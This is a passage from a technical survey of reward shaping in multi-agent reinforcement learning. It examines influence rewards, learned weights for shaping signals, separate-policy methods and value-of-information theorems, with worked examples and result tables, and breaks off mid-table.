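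c = Σ p(b | a) ln [ p(b | a) / p(b) ], summing over the partner's actions b

Here p(b | a) is the probability that the partner does b after the agent's actual action a. The agent computes p(b) by averaging the partner's responses to the other actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one.

Suppose an agent moves or waits with equal probability. Its partner goes left with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it waits, so the partner goes left with probability 0.5 overall. Moving then earns an influence reward of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward would be 0 if the partner ignored the agent.

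In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues calculated this reward from the partners' actual policies. Later they gave each agent its own "model of other agents", a neural network that predicts everyone's next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. This forecast is difficult because the network has to predict how a partner would have responded to actions the agent didn't take, so it has to partly model both the environment and the partner's memory.

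Jaques and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model would make the influence reward noisy. They therefore give this reward only when the partner is in view, which makes predictions more accurate, and acknowledge that this restriction may encourage agents to stay close together.

The noise is also biased, because c can't be negative. Suppose the partner ignores the agent and goes left half the time, but the model predicts a 0.6 probability of left after the agent moves and 0.4 after it waits. The agent then receives about 0.02 for either action, and no opposite error can make c negative to offset this. Prediction errors can therefore look like influence. An outdated model can also keep rewarding an agent for influence over a partner that has since learned to ignore it.

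The experiments used two games, *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, in which agents collect apples and each can gain by acting selfishly at the group's expense. To separate the effect of the influence reward from that of learning to predict, one comparison included agents that learned to predict others as an auxiliary task but received no influence reward. These agents collected more than ordinary agents, and agents with the influence reward consistently collected more still. Each result came from five random seeds with the best settings found. Jaques and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so although these forecasts were accurate enough to help, the experiments don't show how accurate they had to be.

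In one *Cleanup* run from the first experiment, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going to an apple, so a partner could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the partner's view. This influence was useful, but Jaques and colleagues note that an agent may also influence others in ways that don't help them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also points out that the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits. For example, an agent that blocks a doorway has a lot of influence over everyone who wants to go through it.

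Messages may carry less of this risk, because the listener can ignore them. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for sending influential messages, the most influenced agents also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. They caution that this may depend on repeated interaction, in which a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence.

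### Making influence useful

Several later methods try to reward only certain kinds of influence. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the partner's reward, so an agent can lose reward by influencing a partner that does badly. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the environment's state.

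*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures influence over several steps. A learned model of the environment simulates what happens after the agent's actual action and after up to 64 alternatives. The more the teammates' predicted states differ between these simulations, the higher the agent's influence score. This score is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team did better on that step than its value function predicted. The multiplier is 0.88 when the result is two standard deviations better than average and 0.12 when it is two standard deviations worse, so harmful influence still earns a reward, but a smaller one.

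On six maps of simulated StarCraft battles, agents trained this way won 86.0% of the time on average, compared with 73.3% for MAPPO without an influence reward. Yu and colleagues then added noise to the environment model on a map where five units fight six. The separation score in the table measures how well the model distinguished actions with large effects on teammates from those with small effects, where guessing would score 0.5.

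| Noise in the model | Separation score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 95.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 91.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 82.4% |
| No influence reward | – | 90.5% |

This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast can be worse than no forecast. Moderate noise removed most of the reward's benefit, and at the highest noise level the agents did worse than without the reward. Simulating too far ahead also hurt performance. Across three maps, the average win rate was 88.8% when the model simulated three steps and 68.2% when it simulated ten, compared with 75.6% for MAPPO. Errors accumulate over a longer simulation, and at ten steps the separation score fell to 0.49.

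However, this experiment doesn't test what happens when teammates change. In the simulations, teammates follow their actual current policies, which the method can access during training, so the errors are in the forecast of the environment. By contrast, *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a predictor that doesn't receive teammates' actions as input, so it learns an average over how they behave under the policies in use during training. This keeps the data fairly current, but the forecast can't distinguish moments when a teammate is helping from moments when it is in the way.

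### Trusting other agents' predictions

An agent can also use its peers' predictions. Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, warn that agents may learn bad policies if they rely on inaccurate predictions from less competent or even deceptive peers. In their method, each agent j sends its neighbors φ_j, the error that its own Q-learning update corrects. A positive φ_j means the step went better than agent j predicted. Each agent adds the average φ it receives from its neighbors to its own reward, so mistakes in its neighbors' value estimates affect what it learns.

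To limit the damage, each agent uses input only from the four neighbors with the highest reputations. Reputation is a weighted sum of trust and competence. Trust starts at 0 and moves towards 1 when two agents cooperate and towards 0 when they don't. If each step has a weight of 0.1, a trust score of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after cooperation and 0.45 otherwise. Competence is 1/φ_j, because an agent's errors should shrink as it learns.

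The competence score has serious weaknesses. An error of 0.1 gives a competence of 10, while an error of −0.1 gives −10, although the two predictions are equally accurate. An agent that has settled on a poor policy can also look competent by accurately predicting its own low rewards. And because the error φ_j is also the message, the score favors neighbors whose messages add almost nothing to the reward, so the filter may help partly by making the messages smaller. A deceptive agent could also get a high score by always reporting a tiny positive error.

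Raissouni and colleagues tested the method on grids where hunters had to surround prey while conserving battery power. With 20 hunters and 19 prey on a 13-by-13 grid, their agents earned 78% more reward than independent Q-learners and 16% more than agents using PED-DQN, an earlier method in which peers evaluate one another without a reputation filter. In another test, 23 hunters captured at most 96 prey with the new method, 90 with PED-DQN and 64 as independent learners. Agents did better when they listened to four neighbors than to two, six, eight or ten.

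These gains don't come from the filter alone, because the agents also received a shaping signal for staying near others, based on how many were in view. During exploration, the method gave this signal only when it was positive, which is the same mistake as in the bicycle example. A comparison of the system's parts still suggests that the reputation filter sped up learning. But all the hunters learned by the same method and none was deceptive, so the experiments don't test the danger that motivated the filter. The stability analysis doesn't show that the filter guards against that danger either, because it assumes that every agent's policy converges to the best one.

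### Does better prediction lead to better play?

*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents BEPAL, a method that uses predictions only as an auxiliary loss. Each agent has a memory that combines its observations with its teammates' messages. During training, a second network uses this memory to predict the agents' motion and future rewards, which helps the memory retain information about teammates that it might not learn to keep from the reward alone. The agents don't need the second network after training.

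Huang and colleagues removed each kind of prediction in turn. In the football task, three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper. In the other task, five predators had at most 40 steps to search for prey on a grid with obstacles.

| What the agents learned to predict | Football: success rate | Predators: average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and rewards | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
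| Rewards only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Nothing | 8.35% | 39.37 |

Learning to make predictions clearly helped, and predicting motion helped much more than predicting rewards. But the accuracy of reward predictions correlated more strongly with performance (0.55) than the accuracy of motion predictions did (0.41). Huang and colleagues caution that a higher correlation doesn't mean a prediction helps more. They explain that predicting rewards is close to what the critic already does. A good critic leads to good play, so accurate reward predictions accompany good play without contributing much to it.

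In a 2026 version of the paper, Huang, Khan and colleagues report correlations of −0.25 to −0.40 between prediction error and success in football and two traffic tasks, and they interpret results of this kind as confirmation that the auxiliary training helps. The earlier version's caution is more convincing, because the data points for the predator task are individual training episodes, and both prediction and play can improve during training even if neither affects the other. Better play may also reduce prediction error, because skilled teammates can be easier to predict. A predator that has learned to go straight to the prey moves more predictably than one that is still wandering.

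The comparison with agents that predicted nothing is better evidence that the auxiliary task helped, but it doesn't show that the predictions had to be accurate. In Wang's experiments with language models, training on shuffled predictions or random words helped more than training on correct predictions. Huang and colleagues don't report a similar control, but the large difference between predicting motion and predicting rewards suggests that the content of the predictions mattered in their tasks.

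One of their examples also shows that an inaccurate prediction can accompany sensible behavior. Before any predator had seen the prey, one agent's memory placed the prey in an unexplored part of the map. The location was wrong, but an unexplored area was a reasonable place to search.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In BEPAL, nobody outside the agent acts on its predictions. But a public forecast can change the behavior it describes, as when an election poll influences voters, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues study this effect in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025), using a game where a group needs enough cooperators to avoid a disaster.

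In one example, a group of three agents needs two cooperators. Each agent starts with 1 and gives up 0.3 if it cooperates. If fewer than two cooperate, each agent loses its initial 1 with probability 0.5. An agent therefore gains by cooperating only if it expects exactly one other agent to cooperate, because otherwise its contribution is either too little or not needed. A program announces what each agent will do, and all the agents believe it.

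| Announced cooperators | What the agents do | Correct predictions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody cooperates | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |
| One | The other two cooperate | 0 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Two | The same two cooperate | 3 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Three | Nobody cooperates | 0 of 3 | 0.5 |

Two of these forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the agents do much better with one than with the other. A forecast that is wrong about every agent also leads to the better outcome, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a forecast is useful.

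In a large group, a program that keeps retraining for accuracy will usually settle on the worse of the two accurate forecasts, which is that nobody will cooperate. Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 cooperators, and after each round the program announces that everyone will do what they just did. An agent cooperates only if it expects exactly 49 others to cooperate. If the program first announces 50 cooperators, those 50 cooperate and the forecast stays correct. If it first announces 49, the other 51 agents cooperate. The program then announces 51, so every agent expects at least 50 others to cooperate, and nobody does. After any other first announcement, nobody cooperates even in the first round, so only one of the 101 possible numbers leads to lasting cooperation.

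Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups in which everyone affects everyone else and trusts the forecast completely. For a broad range of random first forecasts, the probability that cooperation disappears within two steps approaches 1 as the group grows. The chance that it survives longer falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the group size.

In the more realistic simulations, each agent bases its trust in the forecast on the forecast's record, using Bayes' rule to compare the forecast with its own expectation. Suppose an agent's trust is 0.5, it expects its neighbor to cooperate with probability 0.8, and the neighbor defects. If the forecast probability of cooperation was 0.1, trust rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If it was 0.9, trust falls to about 0.33.

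In one study, neural networks learned to make forecasts for 20 agents, each of which played with its neighbors in a network for 20 rounds. Unless groups needed very few cooperators, a forecaster trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation. One trained for the agents' welfare led to much more cooperation, but its forecasts were less accurate. The welfare-trained forecaster had the advantage of being trained with the agents' exact decision rule, which designers rarely have.

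Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. Góis and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where each agent's group consists of itself and its immediate neighbors, and a group succeeds if at least two-thirds of its members cooperate. The groups at the ends have two members, so all three agents must cooperate for every group to succeed. But if both end agents cooperate, the middle agent's group succeeds without its help, so it prefers to defect. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will cooperate. To get everyone to cooperate, the forecaster has to mislead the middle agent, which gradually loses trust in the forecasts. For some discount factors, the best strategy is to let trust fall, rebuild it with a surprising but correct forecast, and then mislead the agent again.

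The agents use these forecasts directly in their decisions, not as part of a reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about shaping. They do show why low prediction error is a poor test of a forecast that agents act on. In the group of 100, the retrained forecast usually becomes perfectly accurate once nobody cooperates.

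## Deciding how far to rely on the forecast

Before training starts, a designer often can't tell whether a forecast will help the agents or mislead them. The designer can withdraw the shaping signal as training goes on, learn how much weight to give it, or train one policy on the signal and another on the true reward. All three limit the harm from a bad forecast, but each has a drawback when the forecast is good.

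| Method | If the forecast is bad | If the forecast is good |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the signal on a schedule | It misleads the agents until it fades, and sometimes afterwards | It may fade while the agents still need it |
| Learn the weight | The weight can shrink or turn negative, but only with enough true reward to learn from | Learning the weight takes extra experience and computation |
| Train separate policies | The agents can ignore the policy trained on it | The agents have to train several policies and learn when to use each |

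### Withdrawing the signal

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed a method to add any extra reward without changing the best policy, but the method can still change it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) derives a correction that fixes this. But in a two-by-two grid, agents with the correction learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The correction uses the latest learned potential, which had changed since the agent received its shaping rewards, so it discouraged the recommended actions.

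Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The agent learns one table of values, Q, from the true reward and another, U, from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξU(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0.

In the left-right example, where left is worth 6 and right is worth 9, suppose wrong advice gives left a U-value of 4. If the agent's Q-values are already correct, it goes left as long as 6 + 4ξ is above 9, or ξ is above 0.75. With C = 5, the agent goes left in the first two episodes and loses 6 in total. With C = 50, it goes left in the first 13 and loses 39. If the advice had favored right and the agent had still been learning its Q-values, the slower schedule (C = 50) would have been better.

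Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES in the two-by-two grid with one advisor that rewarded steps towards the goal and another that rewarded steps away from it. The agents found the best policy in both cases, and the good advice made them slightly faster. But the schedules differed, because the researchers tried four values of C and picked the one that worked best in each condition, which was 50 for the good advice and 5 for the bad. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose C this way. Their larger tests of PIES, in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, used only good advice.

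Withdrawing the advice also doesn't immediately undo its effects. The experiments used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each value using the next action the agent takes rather than the best one available. The advice influences those actions, and therefore the Q-values, while it is active, so the agent may need further exploration to correct the values after ξ reaches 0. More basically, Forbes and colleagues object that PIES preserves the best policy only by giving up the signal for part of training.

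*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either the advice or its own policy, which it learns from the true reward. This is a bandit problem in which one option improves with use, so standard bandit methods can stop choosing the agent's own policy too early. Suppose the advice always earns 0.6, while the agent's own policy improves steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 100 episodes in which the agent uses it. The policy's average return passes 0.6 only after 125 such episodes. A method that tries the option with the lower average 5% of the time would need about 2,500 episodes to reach that point.

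Lazy PIES, the simplest of Satsangi and Behboudian's methods, follows the advice half the time and the agent's own policy the other half until the advice has the lower average return, then drops the advice permanently. In the example, this takes about 250 episodes. Lazy PIES never drops the agent's own policy, so bad advice can't permanently keep the agent from learning a better one. However, half the early episodes use an untrained policy even if the advice is perfect, and a few unlucky returns can make the method drop good advice. Satsangi and Behboudian also propose two more aggressive versions, which assume that the expected return of the advice or the policy never falls as the agent uses it more. A teammate's changing policy could easily violate this assumption.

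A schedule can also limit the effect of errors in a learned forecast. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, trained a network to predict reward from 10,000 steps of random movement in a two-room grid. They then used its output f as a potential, with a weight that falls in a straight line:

F = [(H − I)/H] × [γf(s′) − f(s)]

I is the number of episodes so far, and H is the number after which shaping ends. The schedule makes the signal strongest at the beginning, when the agent most needs a general direction, and leaves the final stages of training to the true reward. Because the weight stays constant within an episode, the shaping rewards would cancel if f were zero at the final state. The formula doesn't ensure this, but the schedule removes any resulting bias once shaping ends.

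In a four-room grid with random starting points and goals, shaping with one version of the predictor led to the shortest routes. In the simpler two-room grid, the same kind of shaping slowed one of the two learning algorithms. In a small room with lava, learning was fastest without shaping. Hlynsson and Wiskott didn't compare their schedule for withdrawing the shaping with a constant weight, so it isn't clear how much the withdrawal helped.

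Recent multi-agent work also uses such schedules. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that have to work with unfamiliar partners. It trains those partners with a shaping weight that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 15 million steps, so that the final policies optimise the true reward. The weight λ in heuristic-guided learning can follow a similar schedule.

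### When the damage outlasts the signal

Withdrawing the signal may not help agents that have already settled in a worse equilibrium. In the earlier game, two agents get 10 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose a bad forecast adds a bonus of 12 for choosing B. Both agents then choose B, because it is better whatever the partner does. If the designer gradually reduces the bonus to zero, neither agent gains by switching to A alone at any point.

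Without the bonus, A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it with a probability above 1/6. Once the agents have settled on B, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time chooses A in only 5% of rounds. The agents will therefore stay with B, however gradually the designer withdraws the bonus. Withdrawing it faster would help only if the designer did so before they settled. The designer could also increase exploration again afterwards, but in this game the agents would have to act at random more than a third of the time before A became the better choice. In a longer task, that much randomness could prevent them from coordinating at all.

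Experiments rarely test this kind of persistence directly. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) provides the closest evidence. Yang and colleagues trained some teams on an auxiliary reward and switched them to the true reward midway. These teams didn't win consistently after the switch, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable learning and didn't check whether the teams had settled in a worse equilibrium.

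### Learning the weight

Instead of fixing a schedule in advance, the designer can adjust the weight according to how well the resulting policy does on the true reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, describe this as two nested problems and call their approach BiPaRS. Given a shaping signal f and a weight z for each state and action:

- the inner problem is to find the policy π_z with the highest return on r + z(s, a)f(s, a)
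- the outer problem is to find the weights z for which π_z has the highest true return

The difficulty is working out how changing the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that it responds to them directly. The second calculates how the weights affected the most recent policy update, and the third also tracks their effect through all earlier updates.

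The left-right example shows why the weight can be hard to learn. If the bonus of −20 on arrival in the middle state has weight z, going right is worth 9 − 20z and going left is worth 6. The agent should go right, and it will if z is below 0.15. But at z = 1, a fully trained agent goes left and gets 6, and reducing z slightly doesn't change that. The gradient of the outer problem is therefore zero, even though a much smaller weight would be better. If the agent instead chooses by softmax on these values, it goes right about 4 times in 100 million at z = 1, but 27% of the time at z = 0.2. The weight is therefore easier to learn while the agent still takes both actions fairly often, and Hu and colleagues alternate between updating the weights and updating the policy.

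The outer problem also needs informative true rewards from the agent's current behavior. If every attempt earns nothing, all weights look equally good. The two robots open a door once in ten thousand steps, so learned weights would be of little use until the shaping signal had already brought them to their switches more often. A bad signal could keep them away from the switches, leaving too few true rewards to detect that the signal is bad.

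The main experiments didn't have this problem, because the agent had to balance a pole for up to 200 steps and received −1 whenever the pole fell. With two possible actions, PPO, a common policy-gradient method, reached about 170 steps without shaping. A helpful signal raised this to almost 200, whether Hu and colleagues added it directly or used BiPaRS to learn its weights. When they reversed the signal and added it directly, performance stayed poor throughout. Two of the three BiPaRS versions learned negative weights, which made the reversed signal useful, and did better than PPO without shaping.

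This worked because the advice was consistently wrong. When the shaping rewards were instead random numbers between −1 and 1, BiPaRS reached about 150 steps. Hu and colleagues emphasise that this was better than the other shaping methods, but PPO reached 170 with no shaping rewards.

A single weight for the whole task was faster to learn than separate weights for each state and action when the signal was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. When the signal was helpful on one side of the pole's range and harmful on the other, the single weight did worse and the separate weights did best. A designer who suspects that a forecast is wrong only in some places therefore needs separate weights, even though they are slower to learn.

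Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, whose experiments with advice about actions came up earlier, use similar nested problems. Their agent trains on a learned reward of the form

u(s, a) + v(s)r + w(s)f

so the method can change the weight of the true reward as well as the shaping signal, and can add a correction u of its own. It also learns the discount factor used in training. The outer problem is to maximise the true return minus a penalty for a high discount factor. Without the penalty, ignoring f entirely could be an equally good solution. The penalty favors rewards that tell the agent quickly whether an action was good, because an agent with a low discount factor can learn only from those.

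BiPaRS estimates the effect of the weights from the updates made during training. Gupta and colleagues instead let the inner learner train until it has roughly converged, when its average update is zero. The effect of changing the weights is then the shift in the policy needed to bring the average update back to zero. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, the shaping reward has one weight w, and the average update is 3w − 2θ. The learner stops when θ = 1.5w, so raising w by 1 raises θ by 1.5. For larger networks, the same calculation involves a matrix inverse, which the method approximates.

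They tested the method with signals of different quality, again scoring Cart Pole in steps.

| Task and shaping signal | Signal added directly | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, helpful | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| Cart Pole, misleading | 9.04 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, helpful | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, partly helpful | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In Cart Pole, learning the reward lowered the score by about 12 steps when the signal was good and raised it by about 466 when the signal was bad. On these figures, learning the reward would help on average if the chance of such a bad signal were above about 2.5%. This threshold doesn't account for the extra training and computation. The table also has no scores for the true reward alone, so it doesn't show whether adding the good signal helped.

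Both methods are riskier with several learners. In the one in the table, the agent trains on r + f during a warm-up period before the first adjustment. A single agent can recover from this, but a team might settle in a worse equilibrium by then. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the inner learner converges to one policy for any given reward. That may not hold in a game with several equilibria, so the designer may not be able to tell whether a bad result came from the weights or from an unlucky start.

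### A second agent that does the shaping

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) goes further and leaves the shaping to another learning agent. In its system, ROSA, the Controller performs the task and the Shaper decides in which states to add shaping rewards and how large to make them. The Shaper receives a fixed penalty each time it starts shaping, which gives it an incentive to shape only where it helps. It also gets a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states.

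If the Shaper picks a number b at each step, the Controller's shaping reward is

F = b(now) − b(one step earlier)/γ

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the Shaper picks b = 9 once and b = 0 before and after. The Controller first gains 9 and then loses 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the discounted total is zero. As with potential-based shaping, the Controller's best policies stay the same whatever the Shaper does. The proof requires b to be zero whenever shaping starts or stops.

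Mguni and colleagues also say that these rewards never reduce the Controller's true return, but they prove only that there is some finite N such that, after N or more rounds of learning, the Controller does at least as well with shaping as without. The result gives no upper limit on N. Suppose the Controller would find the best policy after 1,000 rounds without shaping, but needs a million with it. The result still holds, with N equal to one million, because both versions are equally good from then on. But if training stops after 10,000 rounds, the shaping has lowered the return.

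The convergence proof also covers only tables and weighted sums of fixed features, while the experiments used neural networks. There, ROSA clearly beat the best competing method in two of four tasks with sparse rewards and matched it in the other two. It also learned to guide the Controller past an easily reached goal worth 0.5 to a more distant one worth 1. But the designer has to tune the penalty for starting to shape rewards. In a grid task, the method worked well only when this penalty was between about 0.01 and 0.1, and Mguni and colleagues leave how to set it to future work.

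ROSA creates its own shaping signal, so these results don't show how it would handle a bad forecast from another source. Only one of its two agents, the Controller, acts in the environment, so the guarantee doesn't extend to teams, where each Controller's best policy would depend on what the others did.

### Keeping the objectives apart

Cipollone and colleagues protected their final policy from a wrong map by training a second learner on the true reward. Yang and colleagues extend this idea to teams and to several auxiliary rewards. In their method, Multi-agent Task Ensemble (MATE), each agent has one policy for the true reward and one for each auxiliary reward. At every step, a controller uses the agent's observation to pick the policy that will choose the action. The controller learns only from the true reward, so it can stop using a policy that doesn't lead to good results.

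All the policies learn from the same experience. If a policy trained on an auxiliary reward wins a game, the policy trained on winning can learn from that game too. Sharing experience requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, as Q-learning can. For MAPPO, Yang and colleagues add a correction that gives experience less weight if the policy being trained would have been unlikely to take the same actions.

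In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train two policies per agent, one on a frequent individual reward and the other on the sparse team reward. Their method, IRAT, constrains the updates to limit how far the two policies can differ. The team policy can then pick up useful behavior from the individual one, while the team reward also restrains the individual policy. The researchers report that IRAT beat the methods they compared it with in simulated football and other team tasks, even when the individual rewards were misleading.

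Yang and colleagues compared these approaches in a StarCraft battle where three marines fight a team that follows a fixed script. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary reward counted only the damage the marines inflicted, so it gave them no reason to protect themselves.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward only | Too sparse to learn a good policy |
| Damage reward only | About half of games won |
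| Both rewards added together | About half of games won |
| Damage reward first, then true reward | No consistent success |
| MATE | Close to 100% of games won |
| IRAT | Close to 100% of games won |

MATE succeeded with both MAPPO and QMIX, a value-based method for teams. Yang and colleagues tested IRAT only with MAPPO. The damage reward was evidently useful, since the agents couldn't learn without it, but adding it to the true reward made them biased too. Separate policies let them use the experience without keeping the bias.

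This auxiliary reward was a fairly favorable case, though, because it led to wins in about half of games, which gave the controller and the true-reward policy plenty to learn from. If it had taught the marines to avoid the enemy, there might have been no wins, and the controller would have had no basis for choosing between policies. The test also used only one map. It didn't include an auxiliary reward that was already good enough by itself, so it doesn't show how much the extra policies would slow learning with such a reward.

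Yang and colleagues prove that MATE preserves the convergence properties of the algorithm it uses, but independent learners have no guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium. While an agent's teammates follow their damage policies, its true-reward policy learns to work with teammates that attack recklessly. If the best response is to hang back, the agent may learn to do that, even though the team would do better by fighting more carefully.

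## When an estimate is better than none

Methods for limiting reliance on a forecast guard against the risk that it will make results worse. This caution can be warranted even when the forecast is free. A well-known theorem in decision theory shows that free information can't lower a rational decision maker's expected result, but the theorem covers only one decision maker, and reward shaping often violates its premises.

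### Why free information can't hurt one decision maker

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs it and traces the idea to earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Suppose an agent sees forecast k with probability P(k) and then chooses an action a. Let u(a) be the utility of that action, a number for how good its result is. Then

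Σ P(k) max E[u(a) | k] ≥ max Σ P(k) E[u(a) | k]

The sums run over the possible forecasts and the maxima over the actions. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each forecast. On the right, it picks one action for all forecasts, as it would have to if it couldn't see them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that sees the forecast can still take the same action every time. The two sides are equal if a single action is best after every forecast.

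For example, an agent has to choose between options A and B, and A is best with probability 0.7. A forecast names the best option with probability q, whichever option that is. With q = 0.8, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

| | Forecast names A | Forecast names B |
|---|---|---|
| A is best | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| B is best | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The agent should follow the forecast in both columns, which makes it right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8. With q = 0.6, the numbers in the right-hand column become 0.28 and 0.18, so the agent should always choose A, even when the forecast is B.

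| q | Follow the forecast blindly | Ignore it | Weigh it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

When q is at least 0.3, an agent that weighs the forecast correctly succeeds with probability q or 0.7, whichever is larger. Below 0.3, it does best by choosing the opposite of what the forecast recommends, much as BiPaRS learned negative weights for a reversed signal. At q = 0.6, the forecast lowers the success rate only of an agent that follows it blindly.

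That forecast is better than a coin toss, so it can help an agent that is just starting to learn. But an agent that already knows A is usually best can do better by ignoring it. If both options were equally likely to be best, following the forecast would raise the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6.

David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this argument to comparisons between two forecasts. One forecast is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, randomly reversing a forecast with q = 0.9 one time in eight produces a forecast with q = 0.8. An agent with the first forecast could do this itself, so it can't be worse off than an agent with the second. Forecasts that make different kinds of errors often can't be ranked this way, and then which one is more useful depends on the decision.

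### Where shaping breaks the premises

The agent can weigh the forecast correctly only if it knows q, the probability that the forecast is right. If it believes q is 0.8 when q is really 0.6, it follows the forecast and is right 60% of the time, when it could have been right 70% of the time without it. Underestimating q is safer. An agent that believes q is 0.6 when it is really 0.8 ignores the forecast, so it misses an improvement but does no worse than it would have without one.

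Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains two arguments that differ on this point. In the first, the decision maker's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and more information never lowers the decision maker's actual gains. The second drops this assumption, but its conclusion covers only the gains the decision maker expects. The overconfident agent expects to be right 80% of the time, so it expects the forecast to help even while the forecast does harm.

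The agent could estimate q from past forecasts. About 100 forecasts would usually be enough to tell a q of 0.6 from the break-even point of 0.7. Telling 0.69 from 0.7 with similar confidence would take about 8,500, but a mistake would then mean only one fewer success per hundred choices.

The proof also assumes that the forecast is only evidence about which option is best, and that following it earns no reward in itself. Suppose the agent earns 1 for choosing the best option, and the designer adds a bonus for choosing the one the forecast names. With q = 0.6, when the forecast names B, A is still best with probability 0.61 and B with probability 0.39. Any bonus above 0.22, the difference between these probabilities, makes the agent choose B anyway. This happens even if the agent knows exactly how unreliable the forecast is, so better knowledge of q doesn't help.

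The agent must also be able to ignore the forecast. MATE's controller has this option, but an agent with one policy trained on the sum of both rewards does not.

Good's proof also assumes that getting the information uses no resources and that looking at it doesn't change the outcome. But querying a pretrained model takes time, and public forecasts can change the behavior they predict. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may not hold in general even when getting the information uses no resources. They recommend making your act depend on the answer to a question, and gathering information only as a way to do this. The forecast with q = 0.6 doesn't meet that condition, because the agent should choose A whatever the forecast is.

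### Why the argument fails for several agents

When there are several agents, a forecast can do harm even if it is free and perfectly accurate and everyone uses it rationally. Suppose one of two people will receive 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances. Each gets a utility of √x from an amount x, so both dislike risk. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50, for a utility of about 7.07.

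If a public forecast reveals who will get the 100 before the two people have made an agreement, the lucky one no longer has any reason to share. Before hearing the forecast, each person's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as from receiving 25 for certain. Each would therefore give up as much as half of their 50 to prevent the announcement. Neither can save the agreement by ignoring the forecast, because the other may still act on it.

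*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes this effect and two qualifications. The announcement does no harm if people have already made their agreements, and it may help them produce more, which can outweigh the loss. In the example, the forecast would have to let the lucky person produce another 100 just to make up for the missing agreement, since 0.5 × √200 = 7.07. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off in a broader class of markets where people share risks.

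A forecast can also be worth much more to one agent than to the group. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, identical people own claims to corn that depend on which of two future conditions occurs. Someone who learns the outcome privately can trade on it and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 by speculating. If everyone learns the outcome, expected utility stays at 9.54, because nobody can gain from trading. A designer who gives a forecast to one agent and measures the improvement may greatly overestimate how much the agents would benefit if they all had it.

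These problems can arise without risk aversion. Suppose two players guess the color of a card, red or black, and the second hears the first player's guess. If they guess the same color, each gets 2, whether or not they are right. If they guess different colors, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. The table gives their average payoffs.

| Who sees the card first | First player | Second player | Total |
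|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the second player | 1 | 4 | 5 |
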